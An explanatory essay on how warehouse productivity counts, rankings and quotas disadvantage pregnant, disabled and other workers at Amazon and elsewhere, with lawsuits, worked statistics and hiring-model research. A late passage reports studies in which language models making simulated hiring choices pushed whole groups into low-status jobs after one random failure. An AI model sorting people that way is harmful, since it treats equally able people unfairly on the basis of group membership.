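In 2022 another Amazon team, Core AI, reanalysed Soteria's data and reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 units an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slow workers might have more "frailty", or an intrinsic likelihood of injury. But it could compare speed and injuries only on the same day, and it acknowledged that some workers might have slowed down because they were already hurt. One man told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder.

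Core AI also had no data on the rates Amazon expected of each worker, so it couldn't test whether people hurt themselves by rushing to meet a target. A skilled picker might safely handle 300 items an hour, while another gets hurt straining to go from 270 to 300. Faster workers could therefore have fewer injuries overall even if the target causes some.

A trial at a warehouse in Washington state came closer to a direct test. Between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift in a different role, and their musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, nerves and the like) fell by 50%. Their average rate first dropped from 300 to 260, but by the end of the trial it was above 300. The trial covered only one site for three months, so its result may not apply elsewhere. But if the result is right, a manager who judged the change by its first few weeks would have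 rejected something that improved both safety and output.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive movements pickers could make before their risk of lower-back injury rose. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* gives the limit as 1,940 in a ten-hour shift. If each pick counts as one movement, someone making 300 picks an hour would reach it after about six and a half hours. Amazon didn't adopt the limit. The Senate staff blame the company's concern for "customer experience", while Amazon says a pilot of forced breaks proved ineffective.

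Amazon rejects the Senate report's central claim. It calls the Soteria study "flawed and inaccurate" and says it never used it. It also cites a Washington state case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, threw out the state's safety citations, ruling that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The ruling is substantial evidence in Amazon's favour because the judge heard from experts on both the pace of work and Soteria, but it doesn't prove that the pace was safe.

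Amazon's other main argument is that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps, not to people working harder. If so, the trend is weak evidence about what happens when a picker speeds up.

*Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that Amazon's 2024 injury rate was still more than 80% above the company's goal for 2025, and that its serious injury rate was nearly twice that of other warehouse employers. These figures don't rule out a decline in Amazon's injury rate. But company-wide rates combine workers of all heights, so they can't show whether shorter workers take greater risks to keep up with taller ones.

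## Breaks, pregnancy, disability and other constraints the count does not record

A picker who needs a stepladder is slower with some items. A picker who goes to the toilet, prays, sits down during a dizzy spell or chats in the aisle stops scanning altogether. If one scan is at 10:14 and the next is at 10:24, the log contains the same ten-minute gap whatever the reason for the pause.

### Half an hour in a ten-hour shift

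Suppose a picker handles 300 items an hour while scanning, but takes 30 minutes more in breaks than her colleagues during a ten-hour shift. Leaving aside the breaks that everyone takes, she scans for 9.5 hours and handles 2,850 items. Dividing by the ten hours on the clock gives a rate of 285, although she still takes 12 seconds per item while scanning. The extra half hour also counts as time off task. In the sum for a worker's rate, her own contribution (W) is 300 and the unlogged constraint (K) is −15.

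With s for her speed while scanning, T for the length of the shift and b for the extra break time:

recorded rate = s × (T − b) ÷ T

| Extra breaks in a ten-hour shift | Recorded rate at a speed of 300 | Speed needed to record 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 292.5 | 308 |
| 30 minutes | 285 | 316 |
| 60 minutes | 270 | 333 |
| 90 minutes | 255 | 353 |

To make up for an hour of extra breaks, she would have to handle each item in 10.8 seconds instead of 12, and she may need the breaks because she is unwell.

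An employer that uses both measures counts the same half hour against her twice. Dividing her items by the hours she spent scanning would restore her rate to 300, but a manager would still have to decide whether the gap was legitimate.

The way she divides up her breaks can also change her recorded time off task, even if her rate stays at 285. Under a rule that ignores gaps shorter than five minutes, ten three-minute pauses would add nothing, while three ten-minute trips to a distant toilet would add as much as 30 minutes.

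Employers have a reason not to excuse every gap, since the log would look the same if the worker had spent the half hour on their phone. But if workers have to explain each gap, their records depend on what they are willing to tell a manager about their bladder, medication or religion, and on whether the manager accepts it. One worker in the Senate investigation explained that they had needed the toilet and still got a written warning for 34 minutes. Rutgers SMLR's *Amazon fired these 7 pregnant workers. Then came the lawsuits* describes the earlier case of Beverly Rosales, who scanned items at an Amazon site in California. She alleged that after she became pregnant, her bosses hassled her about her toilet breaks and slower pace.

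An employer who compares men's and women's average rates could easily miss the effect of pregnancy. If 3% of the women in a warehouse are pregnant and each takes 30 extra minutes of breaks (invented figures), the women's average falls only from 300 to 299.55. But each pregnant woman's rate falls to 285, so all of them would get a warning if the cut-off were 290. To find the problem, the employer would have to compare workers who need extra breaks with those who don't.

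Prayer should affect the count in the same way. A Muslim picker who prays twice outside scheduled breaks, taking ten minutes each time to wash, walk and pray, would record 20 minutes off task and a rate of 290 an hour. Prayer times follow the sun, so a prayer that fits into the lunch break in one month may not fit in another. These figures are only calculated, and published measurements of how prayer affects warehouse workers' rates or warnings are hard to find. Pregnancy and disability, by contrast, are at the centre of two large lawsuits.

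### New Jersey's case against Amazon

New Jersey's attorney general and the director of the state's Division on Civil Rights sued Amazon on 22 October 2025, alleging that it has broken state law since 2015 by denying reasonable accommodations to pregnant and disabled warehouse workers. An accommodation is a change to the job, such as extra breaks or a limit on lifting, that lets someone keep working. The employer must provide it unless doing so would cause undue hardship.

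The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that Amazon's policies forbid adjusting expected productivity rates for an accommodation, even temporarily. It also alleges that Amazon's computers trigger write-ups for the slowest workers at a site without checking whether they have an accommodation or are waiting for one.

The complaint also alleges that these write-ups go out "without human review". This is hard to reconcile with the Senate staff's evidence that managers audit the slowest workers, unless those managers merely pass on what the system produces.

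In one case, Amazon allowed a pregnant packer extra breaks and excused her from lifting anything over 15 pounds. Her manager told her to weigh each item herself, because the system couldn't identify the heavy ones in advance. Amazon fired her less than a month after approving the accommodation, for "not meeting the packing numbers".

The complaint doesn't give her rate, but both parts of the accommodation could have lowered it. If, for example, weighing added 3 seconds to a 12-second task, a packer's speed would fall from 300 items an hour to 240. Thirty minutes of extra breaks in a ten-hour shift would then lower the recorded rate to 228. Excluding the breaks from her hours would bring it back only to 240. To correct for the time spent weighing, Amazon would have to send her light items or expect fewer items an hour.

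Another worker, who counted stock, had an accommodation that excused him from lifting and bending. He couldn't count packages in bins above his head or below his waist, and had to work out for himself which of his assigned bins he could manage. Amazon wrote him up for a low count rate and told him that an accommodation didn't entitle anyone to work more slowly. According to the complaint, Amazon's investigation later confirmed that the write-ups resulted directly from the limits his disability imposed, and recommended removing them and giving him a more suitable role.

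A third worker received three warnings for poor productivity while Amazon was handling her requests for pregnancy accommodations. The first warning came the day after her first request. Amazon wrongly closed that request for lack of paperwork, then fired her three days after she made a second one. It later reinstated her with back pay, although its internal investigation "did not confirm" that it had fired her because of her pregnancy.

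These are the state's accounts, and no court has tested them. The stock counter's case is stronger than most because it relies on Amazon's own reported conclusion, but it also suggests that the company sometimes corrects such mistakes. The state reviewed a random sample of more than 27,000 accommodation requests from a two-year period. The complaint gives examples but not the share of sampled requests that went wrong, so it can't show how common the problem is.

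New Jersey argues, among other things, that Amazon's productivity standards are neutral on their face but have a disparate impact on pregnant and disabled workers. The state can also rely on the duty to accommodate, which requires an employer to treat some people differently so that they can keep working. It could therefore win on a worker's individual claim without proving that pregnant workers as a group got more warnings.

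Amazon says it approves more than 99% of requests for pregnancy accommodations and has processed over 72,500 of them in the United States since 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Claims Amazon Discriminated Against Pregnant, Disabled Workers* (2025). This is better evidence against the claim that Amazon refuses accommodations than against the claim about rates, because the packer who had to weigh each item would count as an approval. The percentage also depends on how Amazon classifies requests it closes for missing paperwork. The state says Amazon closes these automatically after seven days.

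*New Jersey sues Amazon, alleging company suppresses delivery drivers' wages* (Knapp, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 a judge denied Amazon's request to dismiss New Jersey's lawsuit. The state can continue its suit, but the decision does not establish that its allegations are true.

### Pumping breaks and unpaid time

Four former Amazon workers from New York state filed a federal lawsuit on 8 September 2026, which they hope to pursue on behalf of pregnant Amazon workers nationwide. It relies mainly on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a 2022 federal law that requires reasonable accommodations for pregnancy, childbirth and related conditions. A private law firm and A Better Balance, a non-profit group that campaigned for the law, represent the workers.

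In Better Balance's *Class Action Complaint & Jury Demand* (2026), the clearest example of a misread gap is the case of Kristina Green, who stowed items at a warehouse in Rochester. She returned to work in January 2026, about two months after giving birth, and told a supervisor she needed regular breaks to pump breast milk. She pumped in the lactation room Amazon provided.

In early April a supervisor wrote her up for "inactive time", and a manager told her to limit her time in the lactation room. On 20 April Amazon sent her a final written warning for 126 minutes of "unverified inactive time", during which she says she was pumping. Amazon fired her on 7 May for excessive time off task and rejected her appeal, saying she would have needed a doctor's note to pump without penalty.

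Clocking out didn't solve the problem, because Amazon also tracks absences. Workers have a bank of unpaid time off, and Amazon can dismiss them if the balance becomes negative. Green alleges that Amazon deducted the pumping breaks for which she clocked out from this balance. A worker who takes a break can thus stay on the clock and add to her time off task, or clock out and use up her unpaid time off.

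Willamina Barclay, a picker at the same warehouse, had approval for four extra 15-minute breaks a day. She says Amazon deducted each one from her balance of unpaid time off. *Your job or your baby* (Brown, 2026), an article in the left-wing labour outlet People's World, reports that workers earn five minutes of this time per hour, up to 80 hours. If they earn it only while clocked in, a worker who takes four such breaks in a ten-hour shift earns 45 minutes and loses 60. The worker's balance would fall by 15 minutes every shift, even without any lateness or absence.

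Barclay left work in a wheelchair on 16 June 2025 and went to hospital with severe abdominal pain. Amazon also deducted that time and her absence two days later, for which she had a doctor's note. It fired her on 22 June because her balance was negative.

The complaint's thresholds for time off task come from a 2022 Vice article. According to that article, 30 minutes in one day could lead to a written warning, and 120 minutes in one day, or 30 minutes on each of three days within a year, could lead to dismissal. The picker in the worked example would have reached the warning threshold with her single half hour. Amazon has since described different rules, so these thresholds may not have applied to Green.

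One possible remedy is to prorate the standard, which means scaling it to the time worked. An Amazon worker expected to handle 3,000 items in ten hours would need to handle only 2,850 if she worked 9.5. The complaint says that employers must prorate for leave and breaks under rules from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law. But the passage it quotes says only that when the accommodation is leave, the standard "may need to be prorated".

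In February 2026, after investigating a complaint from Jennifer Hatch, another of the four women, the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that Amazon had discriminated against warehouse workers nationwide by failing to accommodate pregnancy and sometimes forcing them to take leave. The finding was not about productivity metrics, and a court would still have to decide whether Amazon broke the law.

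Amazon denies the accusations. Its spokesperson said the women's accounts "contain inaccuracies and omit important details" and that the company had approved more than 99.9% of pregnancy accommodations over the past year (Savage, *Lawsuit*, Associated Press, 2026). As in New Jersey, a high approval rate would not show that Amazon's software excluded the approved breaks from its counts, and Barclay's complaint is partly about breaks that Amazon had approved.

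The lawsuit was still a proposed class action when Brown described it on 1 December 2026, so the court had not yet allowed the four women to represent the rest of the proposed class. When the suit was filed, only Barclay and Hatch could bring claims under the federal law. Green was relying on New York labour law while the EEOC considered her charge, so the claim most directly about time off task was not yet federal.

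Plaintiffs suing Amazon for pregnancy discrimination rely on the EEOC's pregnancy regulations to argue that the company can't demand a doctor's note for basic needs such as water, toilet breaks or a seat. Those regulations may change. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Accused in Lawsuit of Systematic Discrimination Against Pregnant Employees* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to propose revisions in November 2026 and that its chair had called the regulations too broad.

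Disabled workers have raised similar complaints about unpaid time. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says*, a worker named Lyster alleges that Amazon deducted unpaid time and threatened to fire her while she waited for accommodations. Law360's *Amazon Beats ADA Bias Claim, But Not Class Retaliation* reports that a federal judge dismissed a class disability discrimination claim by a warehouse worker in New York, but allowed her to pursue a class claim that Amazon in effect retaliates against people who request accommodations.

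### Why a court in Bologna objected to blindness

An Italian court has ruled on a system that ignored people's reasons for not working. The food delivery company Deliveroo let its riders book work sessions in advance. Riders could start booking at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00, depending on their ranking (Fava, 2021, *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*). The ranking combined a reliability index with an index of participation at peak times. Riders with the highest scores chose first, and those with the lowest had little chance of getting a session, according to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*.

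The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* describes how a rider's reliability score fell if they did not cancel a session at least 24 hours ahead. Riders seldom know that early about an illness or emergency. Suppose the formula were simpler than the real one and measured only the share of booked sessions a rider worked. A rider who missed two of ten sessions because her child was ill would score 80%, the same as one who missed two of ten because he overslept.

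Three unions in the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, challenged Deliveroo's system in December 2019. Fassina (2021), who heads the CGIL's legal office, writes in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* that the unions argued it indirectly discriminated in access to shifts. The tribunal ruled in their favour on 31 December 2020. Deliveroo had to pay them €50,000 in damages, according to the online publication mind (2021).

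Deliveroo's formula ignored the reason for an absence, so it scored legally protected absences, such as those for illness or a strike, in the same way as oversleeping. This penalised riders for using a legal right, and some riders are more likely to need that right than others. A disabled rider may miss more sessions because of ill health, and a union member is more likely to strike. Deliveroo couldn't defend the formula by saying that it treated every absence alike, because that was what put these riders at a disadvantage.

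The unions' case covered strikes as well as illness and disability, so it raised the question whether discrimination law protects union activity. In *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, Purificato concludes that it does, and attributes the system's potential for discrimination to its "blindness".

Deliveroo answered that it had already replaced the system and that the case involved only theoretical discrimination, according to Startbase's *Court ruling against Deliveroo*. The company had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020. Its second objection is fair if the ruling is used as evidence of how many riders lost work, because the ruling concerned what the rule could do. In *Fujishige v. Amazon*, by contrast, the American judge wanted a better reason to think that the policy had actually produced more warnings for women.

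*Frank, Deliveroo's conscious algorithm* (Fernández Sánchez, 2021) calls the Bologna order the first time a European court had questioned an algorithmic system for managing workers. That may be too broad, because five weeks earlier a tribunal in Palermo had considered whether platforms' algorithms restrict riders' freedom to decide when to work, which affects whether they are really employees. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* (2021) makes the narrower claim that the Bologna order was the first to highlight the potential for discrimination.

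The ruling concerned missed sessions rather than pauses within a shift, so it doesn't settle how an employer should treat time off task, but the correction would be similar. Excluding the parent's two missed sessions from her bookings gives her a score of eight out of eight, or 100%, and excluding a picker's 30 protected minutes from her shift gives her a rate of 300.

Software can exclude protected time only if someone records which absences are protected, and workers may not want their employer's ranking system to hold information about their illnesses, prayers or strikes. Green says in her complaint that Amazon's human resources staff refused to tell her managers about her accommodation on the grounds that doing so would breach HIPAA, the American health privacy law. If the time were marked only as "excused", the software could exclude it without revealing the reason to her managers.

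### What the warehouse quota laws require

Several American states have tried to protect breaks by regulating quotas. California passed the first such law in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon had followed by July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024). The laws require employers to tell workers their quotas and to set quotas that don't interfere with breaks or safety.

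Washington L&I, the state's labour department, lists what a quota must leave enough time for:

- rest breaks
- using the toilet
- walking to and from toilets and break rooms
- getting and using necessary tools or safety equipment
- other tasks the employer requires to complete the work, such as clocking in and out.

A Washington State law that took effect on 1 July 2024 requires employers to describe quotas in writing. They can't discipline or dismiss a worker for missing a quota they didn't properly disclose, and they may also owe extra pay for missed breaks. The law applies to certain types of warehouse business with more than 100 employees at one site or more than 1,000 across the state.

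Amazon's main response is that it has no fixed quotas, because it compares workers with their colleagues. California's law defines a quota as a requirement to work at a "specified productivity speed" or handle a set amount within a set time, or face a penalty. If the slowest 5% of workers are those who handle fewer than 240 packages an hour one week and fewer than 255 the next, a worker who handles 250 in both weeks risks a penalty only in the second. Nobody could have told them the cutoff in advance.

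Amazon can argue that such a figure isn't "specified". Its critics can answer that workers can still be disciplined for missing a number, and that not knowing the number makes this worse. Aarti Chandan, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Law that employers would find it hard to give written notice of an expectation that might change daily. Ellen Saline of Washington's labour department said a standard doesn't have to be called a quota to count as one. Saline's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, but California's wording gives Amazon a serious argument.

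The first publicly announced fines under these laws came in June 2024. California fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses where it said the company had failed to disclose quotas. Minnesota fined Amazon $10,500, and the company disputed both fines. By July 2024, New York's labour department had received 28 complaints since its law took effect in 2023. It had closed five without citations and was still investigating the other 23. It was not yet clear how actively states would enforce the laws or whether the fines would stand.

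Washington's list covers toilet visits, including the walk, and probably the time a short picker spends fetching a stepladder. It doesn't mention prayer, pregnancy, pumping breast milk or disability. Some of those needs may fit under "rest breaks" or toilet use, and other laws may protect them, but this list doesn't explicitly entitle a worker to a lower quota because of them.

A quota can also leave enough time for most people and still disadvantage those who need more. Suppose an employer sets a quota of 290 an hour by assuming a working speed of 300 and allowing 20 minutes for the toilet in a ten-hour shift. A pregnant picker who works at that speed but needs 50 minutes would average 275. Washington regulators might reasonably say that the quota doesn't leave her enough time, but it would pass if they considered only what an average worker needs.

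Minnesota's law may go further. Emma Greenman, the legislator who sponsored it, told Bloomberg Law that a performance standard can't interfere with workers' other legal rights, which could include the right to an accommodation. She also said that employers must give workers access to their own data. The picker who recorded 275 could use her scan times to show that she had worked at 300 an hour between breaks.

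## Rankings, cut-offs and models built on the count

A picker who averages 291 units an hour takes about a third of a second longer per item than one who averages 300. If the employer paid by the item, the slower picker would earn 3% less. When an employer instead warns or dismisses everyone below a certain rate, most workers face no penalty, but the slower picker could be dismissed over this small gap if the cut-off fell between 291 and 300.

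### A small gap at a cut-off

Suppose men's weekly rates average 300 units an hour and women's average 291 (invented figures). Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so a line that flags 5% of the men is at:

300 − 1.645 × 30 = 250.65

That line is closer to the women's average:

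(291 − 250.65) ÷ 30 = 1.345 standard deviations

Assuming a normal distribution, the cut-off flags about 8.9% of women, 1.8 times the rate for men, although women's average is only 3% lower. The ratio depends on where the employer sets the cut-off.

| Cut-off (units an hour) | Men below it | Women below it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 61.8% | 1.2 |
| 274.8 | 20% | 29.4% | 1.5 |
| 250.7 | 5% | 8.9% | 1.8 |
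| 230.2 | 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |

A lower cut-off affects fewer people but makes the ratio more unequal. The bottom row is the least realistic, because real rates seldom follow a bell curve that far from the average, especially if workers near the cut-off speed up to stay above it.

Now suppose a third flag within a year can cost a worker their job, as the plaintiff in *Fujishige v. Amazon* alleged. If each week were independent of the others, and p were the chance of a flag in any one week, the chance of three or more flags in 52 weeks would be:

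1 − (1 − p)^52 − 52p(1 − p)^51 − 1,326p²(1 − p)^50

The subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags (there are 1,326 ways to choose two weeks out of 52). For men, with p at 5%, these are 6.9%, 19.0% and 25.5%, which leaves about a 49% chance of three or more flags. For women, with p at 8.9%, that chance is about 85%.

In practice, a worker's rates are not independent from week to week. A picker who is slow this week because of inexperience, a bad shoulder or a distant aisle will probably be slow next week for the same reason. At the other extreme, if nobody's rate ever changed, the same 5% of men and 8.9% of women would get a flag every week. The middle row below assumes that lasting differences between workers account for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and weekly chance for the other half.

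| Share of the variance that lasts | Men with three or more flags | Women with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 85% |
| Half | 26% | 40% |
| All | 5% | 8.9% |

The calculation that treats weeks as independent therefore overstates how many workers reach a third flag and the percentage-point gap between the groups. But it understates how quickly workers with a lasting disadvantage reach a third flag, which could take only three weeks. A manager may also read three flags in a row as three separate pieces of evidence against a worker, even though the second and third add almost no evidence if the same bulky items caused all three.

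### Somebody has to be last

A rule that flags the slowest 5% flags someone every week, however good the workers are. Among 40 pickers, it produces two flags a week, or 104 a year. If the same 40 stay all year, at least one must be flagged three or more times, because two flags each would make only 80. With a fixed cut-off of 250.65, by contrast, the share of men below it would fall from 5% to 0.4% if every man sped up by 30 units.

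Ranking doesn't remove the effect of the 9-unit gap either. If half the pickers in the earlier example are women, the bottom 5% of the whole workforce contains about 3.5% of the men and 6.5% of the women.

One advantage of relative standards is that they cancel out conditions that slow everyone equally. Suppose an employer sets a fixed target of 250.65 units in May, when pickers on both floors average 300 and 5% fall below the target. In August, heat slows pickers on the ground floor by 10 units and those upstairs by 30. The May target then flags 9.5% of pickers downstairs and 26% upstairs, because it isn't adjusted for the heat.

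A weekly ranking of both floors together, with equal numbers on each, would flag 1.9% of workers downstairs and 8.1% upstairs. Far fewer people would get a warning than under the old target, but those upstairs would be about four times as likely to get one as those downstairs, up from 2.7 times. The ranking cancels the effect of the 10 units of heat that everyone shares, but not the effect of the extra 20 upstairs.

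A relative standard also depends on colleagues' habits. In the earlier stepladder example, a short picker scored 267 with the ladder and 300 by overreaching. If most short pickers overreach, one who follows the safety rule is compared with their 300. Workers who skip toilet breaks raise the standard in the same way, even if no manager asks them to.

The choice of comparison group matters even when measurement is perfect. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated a company with 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven and dismissed the weakest member of each team. With randomly formed teams, 32% of those dismissed were not in the company's true bottom 15%. When some teams were stronger than others, the figure was 53%. McEntire wrongly describes the second result as worse than random selection, which would have given a figure of about 85%.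 Warehouses usually compare more than seven people, which reduces errors from chance differences between teams, but a competent picker on an unusually fast shift can still finish last.

Research on ranking people in this way, known as forced ranking or "rank and yank", mostly concerns offices where managers' ratings determine the order. In *Contemporary Performance Management Practices and the Gender Pay Gap*, Grabner, Klein and Sedatole (2026) analysed more than 23,000 employees in 150 organisations. The pay gap between men and women of the same rank was wider in organisations that used forced distributions, which require a set share of employees in each grade, and narrower in those that used calibration committees, where managers compare and adjust their ratings together. Organisations choose their own systems, so other differences between them could explain part of these results.

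Ranking may also affect who stays. *Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure* used online career profiles to show that the gap in tenure between men and women narrowed after companies abandoned forced ranking. In an accompanying experiment, women were more likely than men to leave a forced-ranking environment even when on an equal footing. If that holds in warehouses, ranking could lead more women than men to leave even if both work at the same rate. The people who leave may also be good workers. In *Cut to the Curve*, Bond (2026) found that employees of a multinational firm whose ratings were cut to fit a strict quota were at least 34% more likely to leave.

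The argument for ranking is that replacing the weakest performers raises the average. *A new hope for rank and yank* found such gains in simulations, and suggests that employers could keep some of them while treating people more fairly by putting low scorers on probation before dismissing them. Probation would help a picker whose low score was bad luck, but it would do little for one who was slowed by a hot aisle and still works there during probation.

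An unequal result can look more or less serious depending on what the employer counts. American regulators use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which raises concern if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the earlier example, 95% of men and 91.1% of women stay above the cut-off, so the women's rate is 96% of the men's. But 5% of men and 8.9% of women are flagged, so by that count the men's rate is 56% of the women's. In *Forced distribution rating systems*, Giumetti, Schroeder and Switzer (2015) simulated repeated layoffs and likewise found that violations of the rule were more likely when they counted layoffs than when they counted the people kept on. Violations tended to peak in the first year, and replacing the dismissed workers could keep the disparity higher in later years. The risk was greatest in organisations of 10,000 people.

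### How one lucky week can last

Some employers use the count to decide who gets the best work, as well as whom to warn or dismiss. The work each person is given then affects their next count.

Suppose Ana and Beth are equally good pickers who would each average 300 units an hour in an ordinary zone. They now share two zones, one that adds 10 units to the hourly average and one that subtracts 10. Each week, whoever was faster the week before gets the better zone. In the week before this rule began, Ana averaged 305 and Beth 295, purely by luck.

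| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: equal luck | 300 + 10 = 310 | 300 − 10 = 290 |
| Round 2: luck favours Beth | 300 + 10 − 5 = 305 | 300 − 10 + 5 = 295 |

In the second round Beth has the better luck, but Ana still has the higher rate and keeps the better zone. Beth can overtake Ana only in a week when her luck is better than Ana's by more than 20 units.

If each picker's weekly luck has a standard deviation of 5 units, such a week comes about once every eight years, so the first lucky draw is effectively permanent. If the standard deviation is 10, it comes about once every 13 weeks. The rule's damage therefore lasts longest when weekly luck is small compared with the difference between the zones. Measuring over a longer period, which usually makes a rate more reliable, would make it harder for Beth to catch up.

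If luck alone decided who got the better zone, men and women would get it in proportion to their numbers. The rule creates a lasting gap if the first round favoured one group, as Madden argued happened with stockbrokers' accounts. A gap can also appear if whoever assigns the work treats one worker's bad result as evidence about everyone in that worker's group.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) tested the latter possibility with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, by repeating an experiment first done with people. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the models filled 40 positions, each time choosing among four candidates from four invented ethnic groups, and were then told whether the person had succeeded. The outcomes were random, so no group was better at any job. But after a model was told that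 one candidate had failed as a doctor, it avoided choosing doctors from that candidate's group and made the group's members janitors instead.

People did this too, but the models scored 65% higher on a measure of how far each group ended up in a single type of job. Newer and more capable models separated the groups more than older ones, apparently because they drew firmer conclusions from a few results. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found that stereotypes about who suited which job formed even among simulated AI workers identified only by numbers, although the bias was not consistent across runs of the experiment.

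These are simulations, and the models in the hiring experiment were given each candidate's group. Software given only individual rates can't generalise about a group in this way, but it can still reproduce Ana and Beth's situation.

### What a model learns from old rates

A statistical model can apply an existing gap in measured rates to people who have never worked in the warehouse. In the invented warehouse from earlier, two-thirds of the pickers are men. Women's measured rate is 284 and men's is 308, although they are equally good at the job. The employer trains a model to predict applicants' rates and leaves sex out of the inputs.

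Suppose the model's only input is whether someone has worked in a shop, which makes no difference to how well they pick. In the data, 70% of the women and 20% of the men have done so. Former shop workers average 292.7 units an hour, because many of them are women, and everyone else averages 304.2. The model therefore predicts 292.7 for applicants who have worked in a shop and 304.2 for those who haven't. If applicants have the same backgrounds as current staff, its predictions average 296.2 for women and 301.9 for men, a gap of 5.7.

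The model's predictions therefore retain only about a quarter of the original 24-unit gap. But if the employer hires everyone with a predicted rate above 300, it will accept 80% of the men and 30% of the women. Past rates are the label here, as medical costs were in the hospital study, so a model that predicts them accurately will reproduce any distortion in them.

Employers were using data on their own staff to train models well before the current generation of AI. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, such as sales numbers, performance reviews or how long people stayed. Such a model can learn only from people the employer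 hired, so if it wrongly rejects former shop workers, no later data will show how well they would have picked orders. Raghavan and colleagues also point out that no objective measure of a good employee exists, and that human recruiters rely on many of the same flawed signals.

One of those vendors, pymetrics, later gave independent researchers access to its records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, about an eighth of them for jobs as labourers and material movers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples of success, and the model learned to distinguish their play from that of people picked at random from the vendor's database. The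 games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data broke the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers didn't trace these results to how employers chose their 50 examples, or test whether the games predict good work. But an employer that chose its 50 fastest packers as examples would be choosing partly by who had the best stations.

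### AI in reviews and layoffs

Managers have begun to use language models, usually as assistants, to review existing staff. JPMorgan Chase lets them use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations, but not to assign scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025).

A lawsuit against Meta alleges much heavier use. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs were among the about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, whom Meta chose to lay off. The plaintiffs claim that the company relied on keystroke and activity data, dashboards of how much each person used AI, and algorithmically assisted rankings. According to the suit, many of these scores "cannot be accumulated by an employee who is on protected medical or family leave".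 Dividing each total by the time the person worked would correct for leave, as it would for a picker's breaks.

Meta says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. That answers only part of the complaint, because a person who reads an uncorrected total can make the same mistake as software. All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave, so their number doesn't show that Meta laid off people who had taken leave at an unusually high rate. Comparing layoff rates for employees who had and hadn't taken leave would be much better evidence.

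How well a language model judges performance seems to depend on the information it is given. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Human managers are known to avoid giving low ratings, and the model did too. When told to give the lowest rating to the worst 20%, it gave that rating to only 0.2%. The researchers then had it rate workers in an online experiment using noisy but objective performance data. Human raters had already assessed the same workers from the same data. The model was much more accurate than the human raters and showed no leniency, even when told that its rating would affect a worker's bonus. Its ratings were close to the best the data allowed.

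Analysing data correctly doesn't remove a systematic error in them. Suppose a picker scores 270, the average is 300, and a rater knows that half the variance in scores is due to chance. The rater's best estimate of the picker's usual performance is then 285, halfway between the two. If bulky items caused the whole shortfall, the correct estimate is 300, and a rater who didn't know about the items would be 15 units too low.

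### What automation can improve

Human judgement is a poor benchmark for fairness. In an experiment by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, reported by Quartz, 445 people with management experience divided a bonus pool among fictional employees. Those who had read that the company paid on performance alone gave a man more than a woman with an identical record. A formula that divides packages by hours gives identical records the same score and leaves no room for favouring friends.

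*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) gives consistency as one of the main reasons to use AI assessment, since an employer can apply the same fixed model to every worker. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies in which AI evaluation was consistently more reliable and predicted performance better. Employees did not automatically consider it fairer, and cared more about whether they could understand and question the result. Research described by the University of New Hampshire (2025) found that employees trusted AI evaluations, like AI management in general, more when they anticipated bias from their supervisor.

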